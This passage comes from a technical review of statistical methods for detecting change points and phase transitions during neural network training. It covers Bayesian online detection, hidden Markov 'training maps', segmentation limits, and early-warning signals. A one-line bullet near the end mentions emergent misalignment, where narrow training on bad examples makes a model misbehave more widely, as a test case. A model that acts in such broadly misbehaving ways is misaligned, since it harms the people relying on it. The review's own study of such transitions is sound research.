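where the gap is the distance between two changes. If a change is equally likely at every step, H is constant at 1/λ, where λ is the average gap. The other is a model of the data within a run, including a prior for its unknown parameters. From this model comes the predictive probability π(r), the probability of the new observation given only the r observations in the current run.

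Each new observation x(t) triggers four steps.

1. Compute π(r) for every run length r that was possible at the previous step.
2. Let each run grow: P(r(t) = r + 1, data) = P(r(t−1) = r, earlier data) × π(r) × (1 − H).
3. Collect the probability of a change: P(r(t) = 0, data) = Σ P(r(t−1) = r, earlier data) × π(r) × H, summed over all r.
4. Divide every result by their total, then update the estimates of the run's parameters for each r.

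For normal data with known variance σ², and a prior for each run's mean with mean μ₀ and variance v₀, the last step is short. After r observations that average x̄,

1/v = 1/v₀ + r/σ²
m = v (μ₀/v₀ + r x̄/σ²)

and π(r) is a normal density with mean m and variance σ² + v.

Suppose a stream with σ = 1 has stayed near zero for thousands of steps, H is 1/1,000, and the means of new runs are spread around zero with a standard deviation of 3. The level then jumps, and the next three observations are all 3.

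| | After one | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that the old run continues | 0.98 | 0.46 | 0.01 |
| Probability of a recent change | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.99 |

A single high value could easily be noise, but three in a row make a change almost certain. If the hazard were 100 times smaller, reaching the same confidence would take one more observation.

When the hazard H is constant, steps 2 and 3 multiply the same sum by 1 − H and H, so the probability that the run length is exactly zero is H whatever the data. An alarm therefore has to use the combined probability of all short runs.

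The algorithm needs no fixed number of regimes, but the hazard acts much like a penalty on extra changes. Each extra change multiplies the probability of a history by roughly 1/λ, which adds a penalty of 2 log λ on the scale used for BIC. Setting λ to 450,000 gives a penalty of 26, the same as BIC's for a record of 450,000 measurements, before any allowance for the new run's unknown mean. *Bayesian Online Change Point Detection for Baseline Shifts* (2022) explicitly treats λ as a sensitivity setting. Adams and MacKay used a λ of 250 for 4,050 measurements from a borehole, so they expected about 16 changes before seeing the data.

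Adams and MacKay also assume that observations within a run are independent and share one distribution. A slowly falling loss violates this, so the algorithm will eventually split it into a series of short runs, as PELT does.

### A test on networks in training

In *Sequential Changepoint Detection in Neural Networks with Checkpoints*, Titsias, Sygnowski and Chen (2020) tested the Bayesian algorithm on networks learning a series of image-classification tasks without being told when the task changed. The algorithm monitored how well the current network predicted each new batch. They compared it with their own method, which scores the recent batches with a checkpoint saved before they arrived. The checkpoint's weights are frozen, so its scores keep the same distribution until the data change, even while the network is learning.

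The table gives the number of correct detections divided by the number of distinct changes that were real, reported or both. A detection counted as correct if it fell within five steps of a real change. The ranges cover four alarm thresholds for the Bayesian method.

| Tasks | Batch size | Frozen checkpoint | Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of handwritten digits | 10 | 1.00 | 0.38–0.71 |
| Pairs of handwritten digits | 100 | 1.00 | 0.95–1.00 |
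| Photographs, one class replaced at a time | 10 | 0.24 | 0.02–0.07 |
| Photographs, one class replaced at a time | 100 | 0.98 | 0.86–0.96 |

The hazard is unlikely to explain the poor results at a batch size of 10, because Titsias and colleagues set it to 1/500, fairly close to the true rate of about one change every 700 steps. On the digits, the most sensitive threshold found 85% of the changes, but only 41% of its alarms were correct. A more likely cause is the assumption that the scores are normally distributed, since averages over ten images are far from normal and averages over a hundred are much closer. The comparison on the digits slightly favours the frozen checkpoint, because Titsias and colleagues tuned its settings on them.

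A language-model batch contains millions of tokens, so non-normal averages should be less of a problem. But because a frozen checkpoint's weights never change, it can detect only changes in the data or in the code that computes the loss, not a new ability.

### Letting the number of states grow

A hidden Markov model also does not need a fixed number of states. Matthew Beal, Zoubin Ghahramani and Carl Rasmussen proposed an infinite hidden Markov model in 2002. Its prior allows unlimited states but favours those the process has already visited, so only some of them appear in a finite record.

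The simplest form of the idea ignores time order and sorts observations into groups. After n observations, the next one starts a new group with probability

α / (n + α)

and otherwise joins an existing group with probability proportional to that group's size. For 450,000 observations, the prior expects about 14 groups when α is 1 and about 58 when α is 5. The setting α therefore influences the count much as β and λ do, although the data can override it. Estimating α from the data helps, but Jeffrey Miller and Matthew Harrison showed in 2013 that this kind of prior can fail to settle on the true number of groups even with unlimited data.

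The basic model also tends to divide one long-lasting state into several similar ones and switch rapidly between them. Emily Fox and colleagues fixed this with a "sticky" version that gives extra probability to staying in the same state. Both versions still need a correct description of the data within each state.

### Maps of training

Hu and colleagues applied hidden Markov models to neural network training. In their 40-seed experiments, they reduced each checkpoint to 14 statistics of the weights, such as the average L₁ and L₂ norms of the weight matrices, the variance of the weights, and the mean and variance of the singular values. They rescaled each statistic, fitted models with different numbers of states, and chose the number with the lowest BIC on the held-out 20% of runs. They call the resulting diagram of states and transitions a training map.

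For modular addition, where runs took different routes through the states, selecting by BIC gave six states. On the fastest route to the state where the network generalised, the L₂ norm fell by 1.68 standard deviations on leaving the first state. On slower routes, this first drop was either 0.59 or 2.08 standard deviations. The share of time that a run spent in each state explained 98% of the variation in how long it took to generalise. This describes finished runs and is not a forecast, because a slow run must spend its extra time in one or more of the states.

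For the image classifier, trained on the CIFAR-100 photographs, BIC selected five states in a single chain. The L₁ and L₂ norms rose at every transition. A state model would produce the same pattern from a smooth trend, because each state has a fixed mean and the model can follow a rising norm only by moving through states with successively higher means.

BIC can select several regimes for a statistic that has none. If an ordinary hidden Markov model with K states is fitted to one statistic that rises in a straight line with almost no noise, the fit is a staircase in which each state covers 1/K of the line. The spread within a state is then K times smaller than with a single state, so the log-likelihood is higher by about log K per checkpoint. BIC penalizes each state's mean and variance and the transition probabilities, but it still selects about four states for 100 checkpoints and about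 eleven for 1,000.

The number of states also depends on which statistics are modelled. When Hu and colleagues modelled only the L₂ norm, BIC selected ten states for CIFAR-100 instead of five, and 15 for modular addition instead of six. Each state has 119 parameters with all 14 statistics (14 means and 105 variances and covariances) but only two with one statistic, so BIC's penalty for an extra state is much smaller in the one-statistic model. The count of five therefore depends on how the weights are described, and it is weak evidence that the network went through five stages.

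The branches are better evidence, because a trend shared by all runs cannot explain why some take a different route. Hu and colleagues also created and removed branches by changing the training setup. When they removed two stabilising features from the image classifier, its map split into a fast and a slow route, which converged on average after about 3,500 and 7,300 steps. When they added layer normalisation to the modular-addition network and made its batches smaller, it learned about 30 times faster and its map became a single chain of three states. The maps can therefore show real differences between runs even if the number of states is partly arbitrary.

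### Maps of language-model pre-training

van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, applied the method to 50 language-model runs, with ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Each run lasted 143,000 steps and left 154 checkpoints. They used five states for every size so that they could compare the maps, noting that five was close to the best choice by BIC.

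All but two runs followed a single chain of states. The exceptions were two seeds of the largest model, the only runs with loss spikes. Both entered the third state early, never reached the fourth in the normal way, and later returned to earlier states as their accuracy collapsed. The table gives the average step at which the other models changed state.

| Model size | First change | Second | Third | Fourth |
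|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 5,000 | 38,000 | 72,000 | 108,000 |
| 31 million | 7,000 | 42,000 | 69,000 | 104,000 |
| 70 million | 6,000 | 28,000 | 58,000 | 94,000 |
| 160 million | 2,000 | 18,000 | 61,000 | 100,000 |

In the smallest model, the last four states lasted 33,000, 34,000, 36,000 and 35,000 steps on average. Dividing a steady trend into equal slices would produce this even spacing, but stages of learning have no obvious reason to be equally long. The spacing is less even in the larger models. The text of *PolyPythias* places the second and third changes between steps 1,000 and 10,000, which contradicts these averages. The dates are therefore a poor basis for matching states to known learning transitions, such as the formation of induction heads at around step 1,000. In the 160-million-parameter model, every seed left the first state at step 2,000, around the end of warmup,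 so the learning-rate schedule may have determined the timing.

For the largest model, time spent in each state explained 99% of the variation in final accuracy between seeds. But this is based on ten runs, and much of the variation came from the two unstable ones. With five states and ten runs, even state counts unrelated to accuracy would explain about 44% of the variation on average. More impressively, models fitted to the 31-, 70- and 160-million-parameter runs also separated the unstable large runs from the stable ones. However, van der Wal and colleagues needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps for a reliable prediction.

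In *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, Elgaar and Amiri (2026) asked whether the order of the training text changes the stages of learning. They trained 14-million-parameter models on the same text in four orders, one random and three sorted by features such as word frequency, and fitted one hidden Markov model to all the runs. Every order produced the same sequence of five states, but the runs spent different amounts of time in each. They conclude that the order changes how long the phases last but does not create new ones.

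A single smooth path that the runs travelled at different speeds would give the same result. The search over the number of states provides some evidence against this explanation. It covered every number from 1 to 20, and both BIC and AIC chose five. AIC penalizes each parameter less than BIC does, so on the straight line above it would pick about twice as many states when there are 1,000 checkpoints. Their agreement suggests that the fit stopped improving after five, unless the fitting program failed to find the best solutions for larger models. Fitting the same models to simulated smooth curves, with the same 14 statistics and checkpoint spacing, would help distinguish these explanations.

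## What happens when transitions overlap or are gradual?

Training can break the assumption that transitions are separable, because changes can come too close together or a single change can take thousands of steps.

### How far apart changes must be

Wang, Yu and Rinaldo (2018), in *Univariate Mean Change Point Detection*, work out how much room changes need when a mean moves in jumps and the noise is independent. Let κ be the smallest jump, Δ the smallest number of observations between changes, σ the standard deviation of the noise and n the length of the record. If

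κ√Δ / σ < √(log n)

then no method can date the changes reliably. In the worst case, the average error is at least an eighth of the record. Comfortably above this limit, good methods date every change to within roughly (σ²/κ²) log n observations.

For a loss logged at 450,000 steps, log n is 13, so jumps of one standard deviation must be at least 13 steps apart, and jumps of a tenth of a standard deviation at least 1,300. For 48 benchmark scores taken every 5,000 steps, jumps of one standard deviation must be at least about four evaluations apart, or 20,000 steps. These minimums come from a theory of long records, so real methods need wider spacing. Averaging the loss over blocks of 100 steps doesn't help, because it cuts the noise tenfold but leaves a hundredth as many observations between changes, and the two effects cancel.

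### Changes that hide one another

Binary segmentation, the statisticians' name for the sequential procedure described earlier, falls well short of this limit because it looks for one break at a time and can miss changes that cancel. For noise with a standard deviation of one, it scores each possible split b of n observations by

C(b) = √(b(n − b)/n) × |average up to b − average after b|

and the highest score marks the least-squares split.

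*Wild binary segmentation for multiple change-point detection* (Fryzlewicz, 2014) gives an example with 300 observations and changes at 130, 150 and 170 that offset each other. Suppose the mean starts at zero, rises to 1 at the first change, drops to −1 at the second and returns to zero at the third. Without noise, the score at the middle change depends heavily on how much of the record the search covers.

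| Observations searched | Score at the middle change |
|---|---|
| 1 to 300 | 2.3 |
| 101 to 200 | 4.0 |
| 131 to 170 | 6.3 |

A common threshold is √(2 log n), which is 3.4 here, so a search of the whole record would usually stop without finding anything. In Fryzlewicz's noisy version, the highest score over the whole record fell near observation 100, where nothing had changed. He shows that binary segmentation needs changes to be more than order n^(3/4) observations apart, even when the jumps are large. For 450,000 steps that is about 17,000, compared with 13 for the best methods. Both figures leave out constants, but these are unlikely to close the gap.

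His remedy, wild binary segmentation, scores the splits within many randomly drawn intervals and picks the split with the highest score. With enough draws, some interval will contain just one change. Wang, Yu and Rinaldo found and corrected critical errors in the original proof. The method's accuracy is close to the best possible.

The number of random intervals needed depends on the spacing between changes. Suppose changes in a 450,000-step log are 20,000 steps apart, and an interval isolates a change if it starts within a particular third of the gap before the change and ends within a particular third of the gap after it. About one random interval in 2,300 qualifies, so 10,000 draws give a 99% chance of isolating any given change. If the changes are 2,000 steps apart, the same chance requires a million draws. *Detecting possibly frequent change-points* (2018) accordingly recommends the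 original method for small or moderate numbers of changes. Seeded binary segmentation, which *Data segmentation algorithms* (2020) describes, replaces the random draws with a fixed grid of intervals.

A model with too few changes in slope can also put them in the wrong place. Baranowski, Chen and Fryzlewicz (2016), in *Narrowest-Over-Threshold Change-point Detection*, give the example of a signal that rises until observation 350, stays level until 650 and then falls. The best fit with one bend puts it at 500, where the signal is flat. More data would not correct this, because the signal has two bends. Their method therefore keeps every random interval whose score passes the threshold and chooses the narrowest, which is the least likely to contain two changes. *High-Dimensional Change Point Analysis for Temporally Dependent Data* (2026) extends this rule to many correlated streams at once.

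### What a jump detector makes of a ramp

Suppose a mean rises by one standard deviation in a straight line over 10,000 steps, with long flat stretches on either side. A method that allows one break places it near the middle of the ramp, about 5,000 steps after the change began. A penalised search such as PELT instead fits a staircase of flat segments. At the BIC penalty of 26 per break, it places four breaks, at 1,250, 3,750, 6,250 and 8,750 steps into the ramp.

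If a metric rises steadily by κ standard deviations over w steps, a change-point method with a penalty of β per break will report roughly the cube root of wκ²/(6β) breaks. It will report only one if the rise takes fewer than about 16β/κ² steps, which is 416 steps for a one-sigma rise when β = 26. A single reported break therefore doesn't show that the change was abrupt.

The analyst can test for abruptness by fitting both a jump and a ramp of unknown length. The ramp has one more parameter, which adds 13 to the BIC penalty in a record of this length, and it reduces the squared error by wκ²/12. A one-sigma ramp would therefore have a lower BIC than a jump once it lasted more than about 156 steps. The analyst can also use the narrowest-interval method to look for a bend at each end of the ramp.

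### How abrupt changes add up to a smooth loss

A loss curve that looks smooth can also consist entirely of jumps. If a model learns skill number p all at once at time p, and this removes 1/p² from the loss, then the loss at time t closely follows the smooth curve 1/(t + ½).

| Time t | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss just after the jump | 0.645 | 0.395 | 0.284 | 0.181 | 0.095 |
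| 1/(t + ½) | 0.667 | 0.400 | 0.286 | 0.182 | 0.095 |

If one unit of time is 1,000 training steps, the model learns 450 skills in 450,000 steps. With noise of 0.012, as in *K2-Horizon*, a detector can separate only about the first 27 under the spacing condition. The later jumps are just as abrupt but too small to separate at their spacing.

Ren, Nichani and colleagues (2025) prove in *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks* that a simple network can behave this way. The network learns a target that is a sum of many features, where feature p has strength proportional to p^(−β). It makes almost no progress on feature p until a time roughly proportional to p^β, then learns it quickly. The total loss falls as t^((1−2β)/β), which for β = 1 gives the 1/t decay in the example. The proof covers two-layer networks with random Gaussian inputs, a far simpler setting than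 language models.

In *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 300 billion tokens of real text and fitted an S-shaped curve to the loss on each token of a fixed validation set. Tokens typically stayed on a plateau, improved over a limited stretch and then levelled off. In the examples they compared across three seeds, the same token improved at similar times. The sum of the fitted curves also reproduced the slope of the total loss. The plateaus and the repeated timing are better evidence of real steps, because curves that fit individual tokens well should add up to roughly the right total whatever their shape.

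The total loss can also fall while one ability gets worse. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) tested checkpoints of Pythia-160M on choosing which of two names completes a sentence. Accuracy fell below chance and then recovered between steps 1,000 and 5,000, while the loss on a fixed sample of text fell steadily from 3.73 to 2.80, so no detector could have found the dip from that loss curve.

### Splitting the loss by direction

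Splitting the loss by token does not always separate the changes, since predicting one token may take several skills. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2026) therefore also splits the loss by direction in weight space, where each point is one setting of all the weights. The paper's method, POLCA (projection-oriented loss change allocation), has three steps.

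1. At regular checkpoints, find the direction in which the loss curves most sharply, leaving out directions already chosen.
2. For each token and each direction, multiply the slope of that token's loss along the direction by the distance the weights moved along it, and add a small correction for curvature.
3. Add up these contributions over training, then group tokens whose curves for the same direction have similar shapes.

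For example, if the weights move 0.01 along a direction in which a token's loss has a slope of −3, that direction accounts for a 0.03 fall in the loss. If movement along another direction raises the loss by 0.03 at the same time, the two changes cancel and the token's loss curve stays flat.

They first tested POLCA on a 9.5-million-parameter model learning to add three-digit numbers. Grouping tokens by their ordinary loss curves mostly separated digits by their position in the answer, but not by whether they needed a carry. The table gives the largest share of carries in any group, and the share of groups whose main breakthrough came after step 1,000, when the total loss had levelled off.

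| Curves used for grouping | Purest carry group | Late breakthroughs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 51% | 0% |
| Loss change from single large weights | 79% | 1.9% |
| POLCA with random directions | 90% | 3.1% |
| POLCA with high-curvature directions | 97% | 35.5% |

The comparison with ordinary loss favors POLCA because 50 directions produce many more groups, and so more chances of a pure one. Random directions had the same advantage and reached 90%. Late breakthroughs separate the high-curvature directions from random ones more clearly, although the definition of a breakthrough is loose. It is the point where the curve accelerates most, with no minimum size, so even a nearly smooth curve has one. The low figure for late breakthroughs in random directions suggests that the measure does not just reflect noise.

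On English Wikipedia, the researchers used a 40-million-parameter model and 30 directions, then dropped the four along which the average loss rose. Of the other 26, 22 had at least one group with a simple grammatical description, such as commas after a parenthetical phrase. Some of these groups improved suddenly along one direction while their ordinary loss stayed smooth. This result is more suggestive than conclusive, because the researchers refined the labels by hand and English has no known correct labels to check them against, as addition does with its carries.

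POLCA requires a lot of computation and storage. In the English test, it needed the gradient for each of 12,600 tokens at about 70 checkpoints. Computing these one at a time would take about 880,000 gradient calculations, roughly one for every sequence the model saw in training. Each direction has as many numbers as the model has weights, so storing 50 directions for the largest *K2-Horizon* model would take as much space as 50 copies of the model. Kangaslahti and colleagues name the curvature calculation and the need for frequent checkpoints as the main obstacles to using POLCA on larger models.

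The method also can only be applied after training ends, because it takes directions from the whole run, keeps those along which the average loss fell by the end, drops the tokens that got worse along each one, and groups complete curves. An online version would have to fix the directions and groups before the data arrived, predict each group's normal curve, and set an alarm threshold with a known false-alarm rate. Directions from an earlier run would probably not transfer, since a new seed arranges the weights differently. Groups of tokens could transfer, so a team could find them in a small run and monitor their ordinary average loss in a large one, but this would miss changes that show up only along particular directions.

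### Jumps that come from the metric

An analyst can also make the opposite mistake of seeing a jump where the model improved smoothly. Suppose an answer has ten tokens, the model gets each one right independently with probability p, and the test gives credit only if all ten are right. Accuracy is then p¹⁰.

| Probability per token | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact-match accuracy | 0.1% | 0.6% | 2.8% | 10.7% | 34.9% |
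| Average number of wrong tokens | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The same steady improvement looks like a late breakthrough in the middle row and a straight line in the bottom one. A small test exaggerates the apparent breakthrough, because a model with a true accuracy of 0.6% scores zero on 100 questions more than half the time.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, used this argument against claims that abilities appear suddenly as models get larger. GPT-3's apparent jumps in arithmetic ability disappeared when they counted wrong tokens instead of exact matches. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92% of the claimed sudden abilities appeared under one of two all-or-nothing metrics. They compared models of different sizes, but the same argument applies to one model during training.

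The choice of metric does not explain every sharp transition. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) scored intermediate checkpoints on two multiple-choice exams by the probability given to the right answer, which can change smoothly. Scores still improved only after the training loss fell below a certain level. However, a bend that looks sharp when scores are plotted against loss may be gradual in time, because late in training the loss may take many thousands of steps to pass through it. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) objects that counting wrong tokens rewards answers that look similar to the right one, whether or not the reasoning was sound. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that sharp transitions also occur in continuous metrics and in the losses on single examples, but that researchers still can't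 tell which changes in behaviour reflect a change in the model's internal mechanisms.

### Jumps that averaging removes

Differences between seeds complicate both positions. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small models to add numbers, using 200 seeds at each model size, and tested them on longer numbers than they had trained on. At many sizes the runs split into a group that succeeded and a group that failed, even when performance was scored with a continuous loss. As the models grew, average accuracy rose gradually while the most common result jumped.

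They found a similar split in a language model with 500 million parameters. They reset its last attention layer and output layer, then retrained it from 80 seeds on a mix of news and exam questions. With 10% exam questions, the runs' losses on the exam formed separate clusters (p < 0.001), while their losses on the training text had a single peak. This is good evidence that the metric did not cause the split. But the losses were measured at the end of training, so they show that runs either acquired the skill or did not, but not how quickly.

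Averaging training curves over seeds can make abrupt changes look gradual. If every run jumps in a single step, but the timing varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 2,000 steps, the average curve takes about 6,600 steps to climb from 5% to 95% of the jump's height. An analyst should therefore estimate when each run changes and report the spread of those estimates. Aligning the curves at their estimated change points before averaging is risky, because aligning noisy curves at their steepest points produces a jump in the average even if no run has one.

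### Which streams to split

Splitting the loss helps most when a change affects a small part of the data. Suppose a batch contains 100 equal groups of tokens with independent noise, and one group worsens enough to raise the total loss by a tenth of the total's standard deviation. That group's loss is ten times as noisy as the total but rises 100 times as much, so it shifts by one of its own standard deviations. The table uses the approximations from the 1.1-million-step example, with each CUSUM tuned to the size of the shift in its input and one false alarm allowed per run.

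| Change | Chart of the total | One of 100 group charts |
|---|---|---|
| One group shifts by one of its standard deviations | 1,660 steps | 35 steps |
| All groups shift together, moving the total by one standard deviation | 26 steps | 2,600 steps |

A team should therefore keep the chart of the total and add group charts. For the cases in between, Chan (2015) shows in *Optimal sequential detection in multi-stream data* how the shortest possible detection delay depends on the fraction of streams that change.

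Sensible groups include data sources, such as code or individual languages, and fixed tests of abilities the team cares about. The team must choose the groups before the run, because picking the one whose curve bends most is another search that inflates false positives. Smaller runs can help with the choice. *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) found that skills appeared in a consistent order across four model families with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. Even with well-chosen groups, a transition on one task could be one new computation or several partial ones, as *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) points out.

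Finer splitting also produces more genuine alarms. In the example of 450 skills, one chart per skill would correctly signal 450 falls. A team looking for faults should set group charts to respond only to rises above the expected curve, and leave falls to researchers who study learning.

Keeping false alarms rare across many streams adds little delay, as in the earlier CUSUM example, but trusting each individual report takes more evidence. Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, point out that any procedure with a finite average run length will eventually raise an alarm even if no stream ever changes, and every stream it then names is a false discovery. They propose limiting the ratio of expected error to expected monitoring time. To allow an average of 0.05 false reports over 1.1 million steps and 100 streams, a likelihood-ratio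 CUSUM or Shiryaev–Roberts statistic must reach 2.2 billion before taking logarithms, which takes about 43 steps after a one-sigma shift. If the team limits the share of false reports instead, ten streams that change together each need only a tenth of the evidence, which saves about five steps.

The guarantee can hold for correlated streams, which matters because every group depends on the same weights. It still requires a correct description of how each stream behaves before the change. With 100 drifting losses, the team needs 100 forecasts, and an error in any of them can cause a false alarm that these thresholds do not allow for.

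## Can a transition be detected before it happens?

Most of the methods so far detect a change after it has begun. An earlier warning would let engineers lower the learning rate before a loss spike, or let researchers study an ability while it forms. In *K2-Horizon*, the gradient norm gave almost no advance warning of spikes. Ecologists and climate scientists have a more general theory of warning signals, based on critical slowing down, in which some systems recover more and more slowly from small disturbances as they approach a tipping point.

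### Why recovery slows

Suppose a quantity x is drawn back towards a stable point x* whenever noise pushes it away. *Prospects for acoustically monitoring ecosystem tipping points* (2025) derives the warning signals from the behaviour of small deviations, u = x − x*. Close to the stable point, the pull is nearly proportional to the deviation, so

du/dt = −r u + σ ξ(t)

where r is the restoring rate, ξ(t) is random noise and σ is its strength. Without noise, a deviation shrinks as e^(−rt), so recovery takes a time of about 1/r. With noise, the variance of u and the correlation between values a time Δ apart are

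variance = σ² / (2r)
autocorrelation = e^(−rΔ)

If r falls from 1 to 0.1, the recovery time and the variance rise tenfold, and the autocorrelation at Δ = 1 rises from 0.37 to 0.90. At the tipping point, r reaches zero.

*Choosing observables that capture critical slowing down before tipping points* (2025) uses the example dx/dt = x² − μ, where the restoring rate r is 2√μ. If μ falls at a constant rate, so does r² = 4μ, and an analyst can extrapolate r² to zero to forecast when the system will tip. Such forecasts are rough. In one simulation, extrapolation put the tipping point at about t = 390, but the system tipped at about t = 420.

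Plain gradient descent follows a similar equation. Let θ be the distance from a minimum along one direction in weight space, h the curvature of the loss in that direction, η the learning rate and s the noise in the gradient. Then

θ(t+1) = (1 − ηh) θ(t) + η s ξ(t)

The table shows the effect of changing the curvature while the other settings stay fixed. The last two rows give values relative to those at ηh = 1.

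| ηh | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 | 1.9 | 1.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of θ between steps | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0 | −0.90 | −0.99 |
| Variance of θ | 50 | 5.3 | 1 | 5.3 | 50 |
| Average loss added by the noise | 0.50 | 0.53 | 1 | 10 | 100 |

Stability can fail in two ways. In one, the loss surface becomes flat and the weights wander, which is ordinary critical slowing down. In the other, the surface is so steep that each step overshoots the minimum, so the weights jump from side to side and the correlation between their successive values approaches −1. The loss rises sharply in the steep case but barely changes in the flat one, because moving in a flat direction has little effect on it. A monitor that tracks only the size of fluctuations in the loss could therefore miss critical slowing down that is obvious in the weights.

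The choice of measurement matters in physical systems too. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) studies a system with a position and a velocity. As the system approaches a tipping point, the velocity's autocorrelation settles at a value that depends on friction and shows no slowing down. The position's autocorrelation rises, but under strong friction it starts close to one, so the rise is hard to see. Optimisers with momentum have a similar structure, with the weights as the position and the updates as the velocity.

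The signals can also appear without a tipping point. *Deep learning for predicting the occurrence of tipping points* (2024) notes that autocorrelated noise raises the autocorrelation of the system. *Illusions of Criticality* (2024) shows that variance and recovery time can both grow in a system that remains stable, if one component strongly amplifies disturbances in another.

### Jumps that give no warning

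*Tipping points in open systems* (Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2011) distinguishes three causes of tipping. A slowly changing condition can remove the stable state, random noise can push the system out of it, or an outside condition can change too fast for the system to follow. Critical slowing down is a signal of the first cause.

In noise-driven tipping, the system behaves like a ball in one of two valleys, shaken at random. Eventually a run of shakes in the same direction carries it over the ridge. Neither valley becomes flatter beforehand, so the restoring rate stays the same and the transition can't be detected until it has begun.

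When noise causes a transition, the system's final trip away from its stable state is short compared with the wait before it. *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2013) cites the standard result that, for a deviation of size L under noise of strength σ, the waiting time grows as exp(L²/σ²), while the duration of the trip grows only as log(L/σ). Going from L = 3σ to L = 4σ makes the wait about 1,100 times as long but the trip only about 26% longer.

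Researchers usually don't know which of these causes applies to a learning transition. A network might leave a plateau because the loss surface gradually changed, or because the noise in its batches happened to move it to a better region. Critical slowing down could give advance warning only in the first case.

### Judging a signal only on systems that tipped

Researchers often test warning signals on historical collapses by checking whether variance or autocorrelation rose beforehand. *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012) showed that this procedure finds warnings even where none can exist.

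In one study, researchers simulated a population with two stable outcomes, survival and extinction, and held every condition constant. In 266 simulations the population collapsed purely by chance. For the data just before each collapse, they computed variance and autocorrelation in a moving window and checked whether each tended to rise. Rising trends were more common in these 266 simulations than in the simulations as a whole, although nothing about the system had changed.

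This happens because a population can reach the threshold only through a run of losses. Successive values in such a run are close together and far from the average, so both indicators rise. Cutting off the record before the run starts would remove the bias, but an analyst with real data doesn't know where it starts.

The ecologist John Drake suggested that the pattern might be useful for forecasting, since these populations did collapse. Boettiger and Hastings replied in 2013 by simulating a system with only one stable state. They selected the runs that strayed at least 3.6 standard deviations from the centre and found the same rising indicators. The pattern therefore accompanies large excursions even when there is no second state to move into.

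The error in the title is to confuse the chance of seeing a signal before a transition with the chance of a transition after a signal. Suppose a signal precedes 90% of transitions and also appears in 10% of quiet periods, and one period in 100 comes before a transition. Then

P(transition | signal) = (0.9 × 0.01) / (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.99) = 8%

A study limited to known transitions would report the 90%. Someone who has to act on the warning needs the 8%.

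*Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012) recommends plotting the share of transitions detected against the share of false alarms for every possible threshold. It found that variance and similar statistics can be unreliable even when the system is approaching the kind of tipping point that the theory describes. A field study, *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (2026), compared honey bee colonies that collapsed with colonies that survived, and also found that the temperature signal was of no practical use for telling them apart.

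Replicated experiments avoid the selection error, because researchers can count every run, including those in which nothing happened.

### Losses that move together

When a network starts to acquire an ability, its losses on the examples that need that ability may begin to move together before they fall much. *From Density Matrices to Phase Transitions in Deep Learning* (Hennick and Corlouer, 2026) uses this idea to construct a warning signal in four steps.

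1. Choose a fixed set of test examples.
2. At regular intervals in training, record the loss on each one.
3. Over a sliding window of recent records, compute the covariance between every pair of examples.
4. Find the eigenvalues of this covariance matrix. Each one gives the size of an independent pattern in which the losses move together.

They summarise the eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, … in two numbers. The first is their variance, which Hennick and Corlouer call the spectral heat capacity. The second is the participation ratio, which estimates how many patterns account for most of the movement:

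participation ratio = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

Take four examples whose losses each have a variance of one.

| Correlation between each pair | Eigenvalues | Eigenvalue variance | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 2.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.75 | 2.3 |
| 1 | 4, 0, 0, 0 | 3 | 1 |

If the total variance stays the same, the eigenvalue variance and the participation ratio determine each other. If every fluctuation grows or shrinks by the same factor, only the eigenvalue variance changes. For example, doubling every fluctuation in the middle row multiplies the eigenvalue variance by 16 and leaves the participation ratio at 2.3. A change in learning rate could therefore set off a signal based on eigenvalue variance without any new coordination between examples, so an analyst should track both measures.

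Hennick and Corlouer prove that the eigenvalue variance gives early warning of second-order transitions, the physicists' term for transitions in which the system changes continuously and slows down on the way. They tested the method in four settings:

- deep linear networks, which are simple enough to analyse mathematically
- the formation of induction heads
- grokking
- emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model misbehave more widely.

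The method takes little compute because it needs only the losses on the test examples. The largest patterns show which examples are changing together, so a researcher can start by examining those examples, which an alarm alone would not identify.

All four settings are known for their transitions, so they are a better test of whether the signal can find a transition than of how often it would raise a false alarm. Ordinary learning could cause false alarms. If 1,000 losses fluctuate independently but all decline by half a standard deviation over the window, the shared decline alone makes the largest eigenvalue about 22 times as big as the others. Removing the trend from each loss first would help, but it could also remove the start of a real transition. The method also cannot detect an ability that none of the chosen examples requires.

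### Warnings of grokking

Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, measures whether the order of two training steps matters. Starting from the same weights, the program takes a step on batch A and then one on batch B, and repeats this in the opposite order. If θ(AB) and θ(BA) are the resulting weights and g(A) and g(B) the gradients of the two batches, the commutator defect is

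D = |θ(AB) − θ(BA)| / (|η g(A)| × |η g(B)|)

On a loss surface with no curvature, the order makes no difference and D is zero. Each reading is the median of five such comparisons and takes 20 gradient calculations. With normal-sized batches, a reading every 100 steps adds about 20% to training compute, and a reading every 500 steps adds about 4%.

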